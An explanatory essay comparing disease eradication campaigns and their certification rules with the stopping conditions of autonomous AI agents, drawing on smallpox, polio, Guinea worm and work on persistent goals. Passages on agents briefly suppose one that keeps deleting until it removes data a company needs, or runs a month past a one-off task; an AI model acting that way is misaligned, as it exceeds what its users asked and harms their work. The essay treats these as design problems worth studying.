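# When is a goal finished? Eradication campaigns and stopping conditions for autonomous agents

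## Background: goals without a finish signal, eradication campaigns and AI agents

An eradication campaign is an organised effort to end an infection everywhere and permanently. An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps with little human direction. The two have little in common except that both can have goals with no clear signal that the work is finished. A health worker who has treated the last known patient cannot tell whether someone else is ill in a village no team has visited, and an agent that has fixed every bug on its list has no information about bugs missing from the list. Both cases raise the question of what justifies stopping after the last known case or item.

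Smallpox is the clearest example, partly because the campaign succeeded. Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, date the last natural case to 26 October 1977, in the Somali town of Merka. (Donald A. Henderson had directed the campaign for the World Health Organization, or WHO, the health agency of the United Nations.) Nobody could have known at the time that it was the last. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the 1988 history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, health authorities had to be completely confident that smallpox was gone before they would give up vaccination, so teams continued surveillance and special searches in many countries for at least two more years. A commission of scientists from 19 nations certified eradication in December 1979, according to WHO's *Smallpox* page. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member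 states, declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980, two and a half years after the last natural case.

### Goals, end states and stopping conditions

A goal is whatever a campaign or an agent works to bring about. Its *end state* is the state of the world that the goal requires, whether or not anyone knows it has been reached. A *stopping condition* is the rule a campaign or an agent uses to decide when to end its work on the goal. For smallpox, the end state was a world in which nobody caught the disease naturally. The stopping condition was at least two years of searching without finding a case, followed by confirmation from an independent commission. Because this condition depended on what the searchers did and found, and not directly on whether the virus was still spreading, a badly chosen rule could have ended the campaign while people were still catching smallpox or prolonged it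 long after they had stopped.

A goal is *open-ended* if no single observation can show success, so more work could always add something. "Leave no child unvaccinated" is open-ended because registers miss children, whereas "Vaccinate every child on this register" is finished when a clerk ticks the last name.

An open-ended goal can still be precise. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, counts "a clear objective and endpoint" among the attractions of eradication programmes, and zero cases is a precise target. But it is hard to confirm that the target has been reached. One confirmed case proves that it hasn't, while a month without a case only makes it more probable that it has, by an amount that depends on how hard people were looking.

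### From control to extinction

Dowdle's paper sets out the conclusions of the Dahlem Workshop, a scientific meeting of March 1997 that took up, among other things, what the word "eradication" should mean. Earlier authors had used it for the extinction of a pathogen, for the disappearance of a disease even without preventive measures, and for a halt to transmission within one specified area. A campaign could meet one of these definitions and be nowhere near another. The workshop distinguished five levels:

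- *Control*: deliberate efforts bring a disease down to a locally acceptable level, and the measures must continue to keep it there. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.
- *Elimination of disease*: new cases of the disease fall to zero in a defined area, and the measures must continue. The example is neonatal tetanus.
- *Elimination of infection*: new infections with a specific agent fall to zero in a defined area, and measures must continue so that transmission does not re-establish itself. The examples are measles and polio.
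- *Eradication*: new infections fall to zero worldwide and permanently, and nobody needs the measures any longer. The example is smallpox.
- *Extinction*: the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. There is no example, and smallpox does not qualify, because two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold live virus.

The measures can end only after eradication or extinction. A country that has eliminated measles has to keep vaccinating because a single infected traveller can bring the virus back.

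The Dahlem wording did not settle which terms to use. Cochi, de Quadros, Dowdle and colleagues met in Atlanta in June 1998 and proposed in their *Post-Conference Small Group Report* to drop "elimination". They found that its difference from "eradication" was hard to convey and that the two words are synonyms in many languages. They preferred to speak of eradication within a defined area, where control measures could end once there was no more risk of importing the disease, although participants at Dahlem had already suggested that "regional eradication" was a contradiction in terms. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) still uses "elimination" for the interruption of transmission in a region and reserves "eradication" for the whole world.

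Health agencies also speak of eliminating a disease "as a public health problem", which for leprosy has meant fewer than one case per 10,000 people. Klepac and colleagues say such targets are set for political reasons, and the Carter Center, the American non-profit that leads the campaign against Guinea worm, calls the level "arbitrarily defined" in its list of definitions. Such a target is far easier to verify than zero cases, since a good survey can show that a country has met it while some patients remain. The country must then keep up its control measures.

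### Eight campaigns

Few global eradication programmes have succeeded. Henderson and Klepac counted one success among seven programmes by 2013. Their count leaves out the cattle disease rinderpest, and adding it makes two successes in eight.

The four eradication campaigns before smallpox all failed, and Klepac and colleagues give a different cause for each. Mass treatment for hookworm made infections less intense but did not cure them. Monkeys and other primates turned out to be a reservoir for yellow fever, meaning a population in which the pathogen persists. The other two failures are more relevant to the question of when to stop.

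Yaws is a bacterial disease of childhood that disfigures the skin and bones. Henderson recounts in *Eradication* that the campaign against it examined about 160 million people in 46 countries and treated 50 million of them with penicillin. The campaign had no surveillance for its first ten years. Blood surveys then found far more infections without symptoms than anyone had recognised, and treating only visible disease could never have reached them. WHO and its partners resumed the effort in 2012. According to WHO's *The Global Health Observatory*, yaws persisted in 16 countries in 2024, and its status was unknown in another 82 countries and territories that once had it. A lack of reports is almost no evidence that the disease is gone if nobody is looking for cases.

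*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how early success with the insecticide DDT encouraged WHO to start the programme, and how WHO discontinued it 14 years later after recognising that the available means could not eradicate malaria in many areas. Eradication officially remained the long-term goal. Many regions have stayed free of malaria since, while others lost their gains in resurgences, some of them epidemic. A campaign therefore needs a rule for giving up as well as a rule for success, and it has to keep the two separate, since the end of the work in 1969 did not show whether malaria had been eradicated.

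The campaign against rinderpest went better. The last outbreak struck wild buffalo in Kenya in 2001, according to UN News (*UN declares deadly cattle plague eradicated after global campaign*). On 28 June 2011, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a resolution declaring the world free of the disease, which its *Declaration of global freedom from rinderpest* (2013) commemorates.

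The campaigns against Guinea worm and polio continue. Guinea worm is a parasite that people swallow as larvae in drinking water, and about a year later the worm, now a metre long, emerges through the skin. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports that human cases fell from 3.5 million a year in 1986 to 10 in 2025, a figure that WHO repeated in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress*. In 2025, national programmes investigated more than a million rumours of infection. The same species of worm also infected 683 animals that year, according to provisional country totals, and the rules for declaring eradication require every country to be free of animal infections too. The polio campaign began in 1988, and Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reports that the natural virus still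 circulates in those two countries.

| Target | Dates of the campaign | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | From 1907 | Failed | Klepac and colleagues |
| Yellow fever | From 1915 | Failed | Klepac and colleagues |
| Yaws | 1954–1967; renewed 2012 | First campaign failed; second continues | Klepac and colleagues; WHO |
| Malaria | 1955–1969 | Abandoned, with lasting elimination in many regions | Nájera and colleagues |
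| Smallpox | Agreed 1959; intensified 1967 | Eradicated: last natural case October 1977, declaration May 1980 | *Lessons and Benefits* |
| Rinderpest | Last outbreak 2001 | Eradicated: declaration June 2011 | UN News; FAO |
| Guinea worm | From 1986 | Continues: 10 human cases in 2025 | Carter Center |
| Polio | From 1988 | Continues: wild virus in two countries | Henderson and Klepac; Health Policy Watch |

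### Polio and its two vaccines

Smallpox was unusually easy to spot. *Lessons and Benefits* lists the features that helped eradicate it: an unmistakable rash, no animal reservoir, no long-term carriers, and no transmission from people infected without symptoms. Polio has no animal reservoir either, but most of its spread is invisible.

The *Factsheet about poliomyelitis* from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reports that about 70% of infected people develop no symptoms and another 25% or so have only a mild illness with fever, headache or a sore throat. The virus causes paralysis when it invades the nervous system, which happens in one in 200 type 1 infections and fewer than one in 1,000 type 2 and 3 infections. People without symptoms still shed virus in their stool for three to six weeks. If each type 1 infection independently carries a 1-in-200 chance of paralysis,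 a chain of 100 infections has about a 60% chance of paralysing nobody.

The three types of wild (naturally occurring) poliovirus are separate eradication targets, because immunity to one doesn't protect against the others. Wild type 2 was last detected in 1999 and declared eradicated in September 2015. Wild type 3 was last detected in November 2012 and declared eradicated in October 2019. The gaps between last detection and declaration were about 16 and seven years, compared with two and a half for smallpox and about ten for rinderpest. Committee schedules and politics probably explain part of the difference, but a virus that seldom causes recognizable illness also has to go undetected for longer before the lack of detections is good evidence that it is gone.

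There are two types of polio vaccine. Jonas Salk's, in wide use from 1955, contains inactivated virus and is injected. Albert Sabin's, available from 1962, contains live but weakened virus and is swallowed. The oral vaccine is easy to give and cheap (Henderson and Klepac put the price of the injected one at 20 or more times as much per dose). It also produces stronger immunity in the gut, which makes it better at interrupting transmission. The injected vaccine protects the recipient against paralysis but produces only limited gut immunity in people who have never been exposed to the live virus.

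The inactivated vaccine cannot cause polio, but the oral vaccine occasionally can. It paralyses a vaccinated person or a close contact about once in every one to three million vaccinations. Where too few people are immune, the vaccine virus can also pass from person to person and mutate until it regains the ability to spread and paralyse. ECDC estimates that this takes at least a year on average. The result is *vaccine-derived poliovirus*, which paralyses as often as the wild kind. The polio campaign's main tool, the oral vaccine, can therefore start new polio outbreaks, a problem the smallpox campaign never had.

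### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. To make an agent, developers put the model inside a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file. The model outputs a request for one of these actions. The software carries it out, adds the result to a running record and feeds the record back to the model, which then outputs its next request. The loop ends when the model produces an output that doesn't request an action.

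A cap on turns or spending, a person at the keyboard, or a separate program that checks the work can also end the loop. In the simplest design, though, the stopping condition is whatever leads the model to write a closing message instead of another request. The smallpox campaign sent outside commissions to judge its field teams' work, whereas in this design a single model does the work and judges whether it is complete.

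For many tasks, it is easy to check whether the goal has been met. If the goal is to convert a spreadsheet to a PDF, the agent can check that the file exists and opens. Suppose instead that the goal is to remove every copy of a leaked password from a company's files. The agent searches for the password, deletes each copy it finds, searches again and gets an empty list. The search returns an empty list when no copies remain, but also when the only remaining copies are in scanned images or in folders that the agent has no permission to open. Stopping there may leave the password exposed, but continuing costs money, and an agent that keeps looking for things to delete may eventually delete something the company needs.

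Much of the theory about goals and stopping concerns the *expected-utility maximiser*, an idealised agent that always chooses the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *o* and U(*o*) is the value of that outcome. Some theorists argue that such an agent would never stop working, because one more check can always slightly raise the probability that the goal is met. A language model run in a loop does not contain this formula. Its developers do not write down a U for it to maximise, and its stopping behaviour depends on its training and the software around it. Applying a theorem about maximisers to the agents people now use therefore requires a further argument, and a current agent that stops promptly does not refute the theorem.

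## Defining the end state: what must be true before work can stop

The logical form of a goal determines what could count as proof of success. "Find a key that opens this lock" requires that something exist, so a searcher who succeeds can produce the key, and anyone can check it by trying the lock. Logicians call such an object a *witness*. "Destroy every copy of this key" requires that no copies remain. One surviving copy would show that the work is unfinished, but no object the searcher could produce would show that it is finished.

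The goal of proving a theorem is met when someone produces a proof that others can check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which ended the search for a proof.

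The hypothesis itself has the form "no X exists", since it states that a certain function has no zeros off a certain line, apart from a known set of trivial ones. Because the function has infinitely many zeros, computing them one at a time could have refuted the hypothesis but never proved it. A proof covers all the zeros at once by deriving the claim from axioms in finitely many steps. Staff on an eradication campaign cannot derive the absence of a virus in every village from axioms, so they have to search the villages for it.

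Searchers can prove that something is absent if they have a complete list of places to look, a test that never misses, and some guarantee that nothing moves between places during the check. An agent that has to delete every temporary file from one folder can meet all of these conditions. Health workers usually meet none of them, so at best they can show that a disease is very probably absent. They also need to define exactly what has to be absent and from where, and several campaigns changed that definition after decades of work.

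### Smallpox: from vaccinations to cases

WHO's first working definition of smallpox eradication dates from 1962. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the 1988 history of the campaign, the Director-General proposed that a country could consider the disease eradicated if it had no cases in the three years after "a satisfactory vaccination programme" ended. The three years began when the programme ended, and the definition set no standard for finding cases, so a country that vaccinated widely could meet it without looking for cases.

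This fitted how health officials worked before 1967, when, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, they measured progress mainly by the number of vaccinations performed. They thought case reports too deficient to mean anything and did nothing to improve them. In the early 1960s, several countries reported with satisfaction that they were vaccinating half or more of their population every year, but smallpox remained common because the vaccine was poor and nobody supervised the work. Counting vaccinations probably appealed to officials partly because an inspector could check for a register entry and, if the vaccination took, a scar, while a prevented infection left nothing to inspect.

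In 1967, a WHO scientific group redefined smallpox eradication as "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus". The definition was published in 1968, and an expert committee restated it in 1971. A country with active surveillance had to go at least two years after its last known case before it was considered probable that transmission had stopped. The number of vaccinations was no longer a criterion, so a country could qualify with fewer vaccinations if it had stopped transmission, but not by giving everyone useless vaccine.

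The whole campaign was now measured by the number of cases, so staff had to find cases to know how they were doing. From 1974 the programme aimed to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to begin containing them within 48 hours of discovery. Staff still counted scars, with a target of 80% of people in each area, but only to check whether vaccination teams had done their job.

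The new definition depended on the biology of smallpox. The disease has no hidden carriers or animal reservoir, so if there were no visible cases, there was no natural smallpox. *The Certification of Eradication* notes that the same criterion would be impossible for plague or tuberculosis.

The definition was also deliberately narrow. Some experts had urged WHO to require the destruction of all stocks of the virus, but the programme required only an end to human transmission, partly because teams could verify that and could not inspect every laboratory freezer in the world. Contained importations did not count against a country either. When an outbreak in Birmingham, England, in August and September 1978 was linked to a university laboratory working with the virus, the Global Commission that certified eradication treated it like an importation, and the case of October 1977 remained the last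 natural one. Meeting the definition therefore did not guarantee that nobody would ever catch smallpox again.

### Hosts and viruses outside the definition

The Rockefeller Foundation's International Health Commission nominated yellow fever for global eradication in 1915 without knowing that the virus also lived in animals. Researchers realised this only in the mid-1930s. Ending every human case would not have ended the infection, because mosquitoes could carry the virus back from monkeys to people. Health authorities replaced the global goal with that of removing the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads the disease in towns, from countries in the Americas.

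In a more recent example, the Guinea worm campaign cut human cases by 99.9% between 1986 and 2010. This seemed to confirm what researchers believed about the parasite's life cycle. WHO's *Summary of the Fortieth Meeting of the International Task Force* (2026) recounts that there therefore appeared to be little need for more research into its biology. Investigators then found the worm in dogs in Chad in 2012 and in cats and baboons the following year. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues explain in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* that infected dogs contaminate water, which sustains transmission to people, cats and other dogs. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports a genetic analysis of worms from the border between Cameroon and Chad that found a single population shared by humans, dogs and cats. Zero human cases would therefore be unlikely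 to last while dogs remained infected.

WHO's *International Commission for the Certification of Dracunculiasis Eradication* now defines worldwide eradication as the confirmed absence of emerging adult female worms, in humans and animals, for at least three consecutive years. The figures for 2025, from the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026), and those for 2024, from Hopkins and colleagues, show how much difference including animals makes.

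| Country | Human cases, 2025 | Infected animals, 2025 | Infected animals, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 0 | 70 | 39 |
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 | 310 |
| Chad | 4 | 146 | 281 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 | 28 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 684 | 664 |

Angola has reported no human cases for five years. It could have met the three-year requirement under a rule that covered only people, even though the number of infected dogs it found rose by 79% in 2025. Cameroon had no human cases in 2024 or 2025, but it had nearly two-thirds of the world's known infections in 2025.

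The word "emerging" also excludes some infected animals. In 2025 South Sudan found 13 wild animals, including wildcats, servals and a hyena, with worms that had not yet broken through the skin, and Ethiopia found a baboon with five such worms. None of these animals is among the 684. The three-year requirement largely makes up for this omission, because a worm takes 10 to 14 months to mature and emerge. Any worm inside an animal when the three years begin will emerge well before they end, but it will be counted only if someone sees it.

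The count for 2026 is incomplete. By late May the Carter Center had recorded one human case, a 29-year-old man in Ethiopia whose worm emerged in January. In July, health authorities in the Malian district of Macina confirmed another, according to Studio Tamani's *Macina : un cas humain de ver de Guinée enregistré, la sensibilisation renforcée* (2026). Mali had reported no human case since 2023. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) concludes that "the target still feels some distance away".

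Certification takes years after the last worm emerges. Under WHO's procedure, a country where the worm is endemic must first document at least three consecutive calendar years without a locally acquired human case or, where relevant, an animal infection, with working surveillance nationwide throughout. It then submits a dossier, an international team visits, and a commission advises WHO on whether to certify the country. Once every country is certified, WHO will conduct three more years of global surveillance before declaring eradication. If the last worm emerged on the last day of 2026, the declaration could not come before 2033.

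WHO has certified 200 countries, areas and territories. Sudan is not among them, although it has reported no confirmed locally acquired cases since 2002 and has never found an infected animal. It may well have reached the end state years ago, but it cannot satisfy the stopping condition because insecurity keeps inspectors and surveillance staff out of parts of the country.

The polio campaign had to add vaccine-derived viruses to its definition of the end state. Its original criteria for certifying a region covered only wild poliovirus, so a region could qualify while vaccine-derived virus was still paralysing children there, as happened in Africa. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2022) describes the African region as already certified, but also lists northern Nigeria, eastern Congo and Somalia among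 the places that accounted for most of the world's transmission of vaccine-derived type 2 virus.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication (GCC) reviews criteria* (2018) reports that the commission recommended certifying the end of wild poliovirus first and confirming the absence of vaccine-derived virus later, after countries had withdrawn the oral vaccine. The wild virus comes first because countries cannot safely stop using the oral vaccine until that virus is gone, and new vaccine-derived strains can arise as long as the vaccine is in use. In June 2022, thirty-four years after the campaign began, the commission recommended adding the absence of circulating vaccine-derived type 2 virus to its formal remit, but it still had no criteria for confirming that absence and planned to set up an expert group to help write them.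 One open question was how the criteria should account for people with immune deficiencies who shed the virus for long periods and might, though this is unlikely, start new transmission.

Such late changes sometimes deserve criticism, but they can be justified if they serve the purpose of these campaigns, which was to let people stop taking precautions without the disease coming back. A proposed end state is good enough if it would allow this. "No human cases" is not enough for yellow fever or Guinea worm because animals can reinfect people. "No wild virus" is not enough for polio as long as vaccine-derived strains circulate. The smallpox definition is good enough if the remaining laboratory stocks stay locked up.

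If an agent is told to remove a leaked password from a company's files, the instruction doesn't cover backups, laptops or old chat messages, any of which could expose the password again. Searching those places too would help, but the agent would still be trying to show that no copy remains. The purpose is presumably to keep intruders out. Changing the password does that better, and the agent can check the result by trying the old password on each system that used to accept it. An open-ended goal can sometimes be replaced with a checkable one like this when the thing to be removed matters only because of what someone could do with it. No eradication campaign has found an equivalent way to make a virus harmless.

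### Reaching a state and keeping it

*On the life-cycle of BDI agent goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) discusses achievement and maintenance goals for software agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). An *achievement goal* is to bring about a state once, and the agent can drop it once that state holds. A *maintenance goal* is to keep a state in being, so the agent retains it even while the state holds and may never drop it.

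Measles elimination is a maintenance goal, but a country must first achieve it by ending local transmission. It then has to keep the virus from re-establishing itself. Isolated imported cases do not affect a country's elimination status, but it can lose that status if transmission takes hold again. Its health ministry therefore cannot stop this work unless measles is eradicated worldwide.

Guinea worm eradication involves both kinds of goal. Worldwide eradication is an achievement goal, but to reach it each country must end transmission and then stay free of the disease until all the others have done the same. Cameroon reported no cases after 1997 and was certified free of the disease in 2007, but the worm returned from Chad in 2019. According to Hopkins and colleagues, slow remobilisation allowed local transmission to become established again. WHO declared the country endemic again in April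 2026.

A period without cases could be the result of measures that are still running, so it does not by itself show which kind of goal a campaign has met. WHO's malaria programme therefore required an area to go three consecutive years without evidence of transmission, the last two without general mosquito control, before it could enter the official register of areas free of malaria. An area kept free of malaria only by regular spraying would probably fail this test.

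Instructions to AI agents often don't specify whether the agent should reach a state once or maintain it. "Make sure there are no duplicate records in the database" could mean removing today's duplicates and finishing, or continuing to remove them as clerks add new ones. An agent still running a month later has overstepped its task if the user meant the first, while one that finished after an hour has abandoned its task if the user meant the second. More evidence about the database would not help, because the uncertainty is about what the user wants.

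### When an agent may drop a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state exactly when a committed agent should let go of a goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, describe an agent's commitment through the conditions under which it can drop its goals. The central idea, which they also develop in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), is the *persistent goal*. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* be true if:

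- *x* has the goal that *p* be true at some later time;
- *x* believes that *p* is not true now;
- *x* will not give up the goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

With BEL for belief and □ for "always", the third condition is

BEFORE ( BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ).

The formula means that *x* can give up the goal only after coming to hold one of the two beliefs. Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker commitment, which the agent can drop when it stops believing that the reason for it holds. For example, someone looking for a pharmacy for a sick friend can stop looking when the friend recovers.

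The smallpox campaign ended because its leaders came to believe that the disease had been eradicated. The original yellow fever campaign gave up its global goal because health authorities came to believe that eradication was unachievable. Malaria fits these two categories less neatly, since WHO ended its programme in 1969 but kept eradication as a long-term aim. Thangarajah and colleagues include a state for such cases, in which an agent suspends a goal and can resume it later.

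The third condition does not mention whether *p* is true. If *x* wrongly believes that *p* is true, the definition allows *x* to stop, which is *premature termination*. If *p* is true but *x* does not believe it, *x* has to continue, which is *missed termination*. The leaders of the smallpox campaign deliberately accepted missed termination because they preferred two extra years of searching to the risk of stopping too early.

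An agent cannot directly follow a rule to stop only when *p* is true, or only when it *knows* that *p* is true. It has access only to its evidence and beliefs, and it cannot tell a false belief that seems well supported from knowledge. A designer can change how much evidence the agent needs before it forms the belief, but the definition of a persistent goal sets no standard for this. An agent that concludes after one careless search that nothing remains has still kept its commitment in Cohen and Levesque's sense.

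Later designs have the same gap. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes agents that compare what they observe with what they expected from their plan. If the two differ, the agent can continue, repair the plan, or drop the goal as completed or failed. This works well when failure produces an unexpected observation, such as when an underwater vehicle drifts off course. When the goal is that nothing remains, the agent expects its search to find nothing, and it gets that result both when nothing remains and when the search has missed something.

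A team also needs a way to stop together. In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque extended their account to joint intentions, in which several agents commit to a shared goal. A member who privately concludes that the goal has been met, is impossible or is no longer relevant may not simply leave, but acquires the goal of making that conclusion mutually believed, meaning that everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Without this rule, the others might keep working on a finished task or, if the goal was impossible, keep relying on help that was no longer coming.

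The savings from smallpox eradication came from ending routine vaccination everywhere and no longer requiring it for travellers. *The Certification of Eradication* explains that health officials and scientists around the world first had to be convinced that the disease was gone. A health ministry that was sure its own country was free of smallpox could not achieve these savings alone.

An agent that must tell its team when a job is complete can still be wrong. If the others accept its mistaken report, one error stops the whole group. The smallpox programme guarded against this by sending in assessors independent of both the country concerned and WHO, which people might have suspected of wanting a favourable result.

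## Surveillance and certification: how a campaign shows that nothing is left

A commission that visits a country for three or four weeks can examine only a tiny fraction of its people, so it reviews how the country searched for cases and judges whether that search would have found any that remained. *Surveillance* is the organised search for remaining cases, infections or organisms, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it finds the target if the target is there. *Certification* is a formal finding by an independent body that a campaign has reached its end state. Certifiers never observe the end state directly, so their finding is only as reliable as their estimate of sensitivity.

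WHO took this approach from two earlier efforts. In 1954 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, began certifying countries free of the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*. It eventually required at least a year without the mosquito and three surveys, with PAHO technicians taking part in the last. WHO later sent teams to check claims that areas were free of malaria. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, these programmes showed that an outside team could not confirm such a claim entirely by itself. It had to rely on the country's own records and use field visits to check their quality.

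### Smallpox, starting with South America

Brazil had the last smallpox case in the Americas in April 1971. Certification required two years without a known case, so WHO's smallpox unit had until 1973 to prepare the first certification of a continent. The experts who chose two years in 1967 had hardly discussed the number, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, staff discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well within the two-year limit. The unit later believed that one year would be enough in countries with intensive surveillance, but kept to two for safety.

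WHO sent staff and consultants to prepare reports on every South American country except Chile, whose isolation put it at little risk. The Amazon basin was a particular worry because it had few health posts. Smallpox teams worked with the malaria service to cover the whole Brazilian part of the basin, vaccinating people wherever they found them and asking about smallpox. An international commission met in August 1973 and certified the continent free of smallpox.

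The commission reached the right conclusion by a poor method. The Brazilian government insisted that its own Secretary of Public Health be the chairman, and other members had also worked on the eradication programme. WHO gave the commission no detailed plan, and the members examined the records superficially. They recommended that routine vaccination continue throughout the continent, although the point of eradication was to make vaccination unnecessary. Such a commission might well have certified South America even if smallpox had survived somewhere in the Amazon.

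WHO corrected most of these faults in Indonesia, which had its last case in January 1972. It asked the governments of Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission, since these neighbours had the most to lose from a mistake. Both nominees arrived doubtful. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought people in the slums of Jakarta almost certainly still had smallpox. The smallpox unit welcomed their doubts, because evidence that convinced them would probably convince others. A senior Indonesian health official invited the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". She was herself a member, though WHO excluded officials of the country under review from most later commissions.

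Every commission from Indonesia onwards had to either conclude that the country had eradicated smallpox or list the specific measures that would convince its members. A doubtful commission therefore had to state what evidence was missing, so the country knew what to do next.

### How the smallpox teams tested their own searches

Search teams concentrated on places where an unreported case was most likely, such as the sites of the last outbreaks, border areas and districts with few health workers. They usually tried to cover communities containing at least 20–25% of the population. In the last countries to become free of smallpox, including India, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, they went from house to house across the whole country. Other staff then checked the searchers' work by revisiting randomly chosen houses and villages, covering up to 10% of the searched places each month.

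The teams used pockmarks as a record of past cases. About 70% of people who survived the severe Asian form of smallpox had permanent facial scars, and villagers could usually remember when someone had fallen ill. If no child born since the last known case had such scars, the disease had probably not continued unnoticed. National teams surveyed 39 countries in Africa and Asia and found no child who had caught smallpox after the last reported case.

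These surveys were most useful in western Africa, where active surveillance had largely lapsed by the time a commission arrived in 1976, six years after the last case. Teams there examined children up to the age of 15, some of whom had caught smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no scarred faces had probably searched badly. Scientists call this a *positive control*, a test on something known to be present that shows whether a negative result can be trusted. Someone could test an agent's search for leaked passwords the same way, by planting a few copies and checking whether the agent finds them.

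The milder form of smallpox seldom left scars. In Somalia, only 7% of patients had five or more facial pockmarks a year after recovery. Countries where this form had been common tested their surveillance on chickenpox instead, because people easily confused the two diseases and chickenpox was still spreading. A system that detected most chickenpox outbreaks would very probably have detected smallpox too. WHO asked for specimens from at least one patient in each outbreak and sent them to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow. Counting specimens from all sources, the laboratories found smallpox virus in 86 of the 288 they tested in 1974 and in none of the 4,650 they tested in 1978.

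Staff also needed a way to handle unofficial reports. In 1974 India introduced a *rumour register*, in which health workers entered every suspected case of smallpox and later every case of fever with a rash. Qualified staff investigated each entry. WHO opened an international register in Geneva in 1978. Official channels could miss even large outbreaks. In 1971 neither the Indian government nor WHO knew about smallpox in the Salt Lake refugee camp in West Bengal until an American epidemiologist noticed patients with the disease in a television news film.

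Several countries paid rewards to people who reported a smallpox case, and raised the amount as cases became rarer. In 1978 WHO offered 1,000 US dollars for a laboratory-confirmed case caught from another person. Reports arrived from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms, so nobody collected the money. An unclaimed reward is evidence that the disease is gone only if people know about the reward. Searchers therefore asked villagers whether they had heard of it and how much it was. The amount changed from time to time, so an outdated answer suggested that the villagers had not heard from the campaign recently.

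### From country files to a global certificate

Each country that expected a commission compiled a file with the results of its searches, surveys and laboratory tests. The file also compared the number of routine reports health posts should have sent with the number they sent. Commission members studied the file for two or three days in the capital, then split into teams of one or two and travelled for one to three weeks. They chose which villages to visit themselves and favoured areas with the weakest documentation or an unusual risk of smallpox.

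WHO checked more closely where the risk was higher, and it singled out 79 countries for special measures. International commissions certified 63 of them, and the Global Commission assessed the other 16 through expert visits or detailed reports. The remaining 121 countries and territories only had to provide a signed government statement that there had been no smallpox for at least two years. On 9 December 1979 the Global Commission accepted the last two countries, China and Democratic Kampuchea (now Cambodia), as free of smallpox, and its members signed the certificate of global eradication.

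The evidence on China was incomplete. Most experts believed that the country had stopped transmission in about 1960, and a WHO team visited in 1979. WHO did not learn until 1984 of outbreaks there in the mid-1960s, caused by practitioners who tried to protect people by infecting them with material from smallpox patients. The missing information did not change the verdict, because any surviving chain of infection would have had to produce cases unnoticed for well over a decade. A long interval can compensate for weak surveillance when a disease is as conspicuous as smallpox. This was also the main argument for certifying western Africa, which had gone six years without smallpox and whose health workers had detected rare diseases such as human monkeypox and Lassa fever.

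### Rinderpest: stop vaccinating, then test

Rinderpest certification relied more on blood tests. The last surviving strain often made cattle only mildly ill, so veterinarians could not depend on seeing sick animals and looked for antibodies, which remain in the blood after an infection. Vaccination also produces antibodies, and the tests could not distinguish these from antibodies produced by infection. Countries therefore had to stop vaccinating, wait until there were enough unvaccinated young animals, and test those.

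The World Organisation for Animal Health assessed the evidence country by country, and a joint committee with FAO reviewed all of it before eradication was declared in 2011. Countries had stopped vaccinating before anyone could be sure that the virus was gone. This was risky because it left herds vulnerable, but it also made the evidence stronger. If the virus had still been circulating, it would have infected some of the growing number of unprotected animals, and blood tests would have detected those infections.

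### How the polio programme tests its detector

Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so clinics see only the few who become paralysed. This *acute flaccid paralysis*, in which a limb suddenly becomes weak and limp, has several other possible causes. The polio programme asks health workers to report every child with this symptom, whatever they think the cause is, and to send stool samples to a laboratory.

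The other causes of paralysis serve as a positive control, because they paralyse at least about one in every 100,000 children under 15 each year, even where there is no polio. An area that reports fewer cases than this is probably missing some paralysed children, and could miss one with polio. Reaching the benchmark shows that an area's health workers notice paralysis, but not that they would notice polio infections that cause no paralysis.

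Surveillance produces many false alarms. In the first months of 2026, countries reported 35,062 cases of acute flaccid paralysis, according to PAHO (2026). Seven were wild polio and 66 were vaccine-derived, while 8,399 still awaited a final classification, about a quarter of them for more than 90 days. Countries reported about a fifth fewer cases than at the same point in 2025. Late reporting may explain the drop, but so could weaker surveillance.

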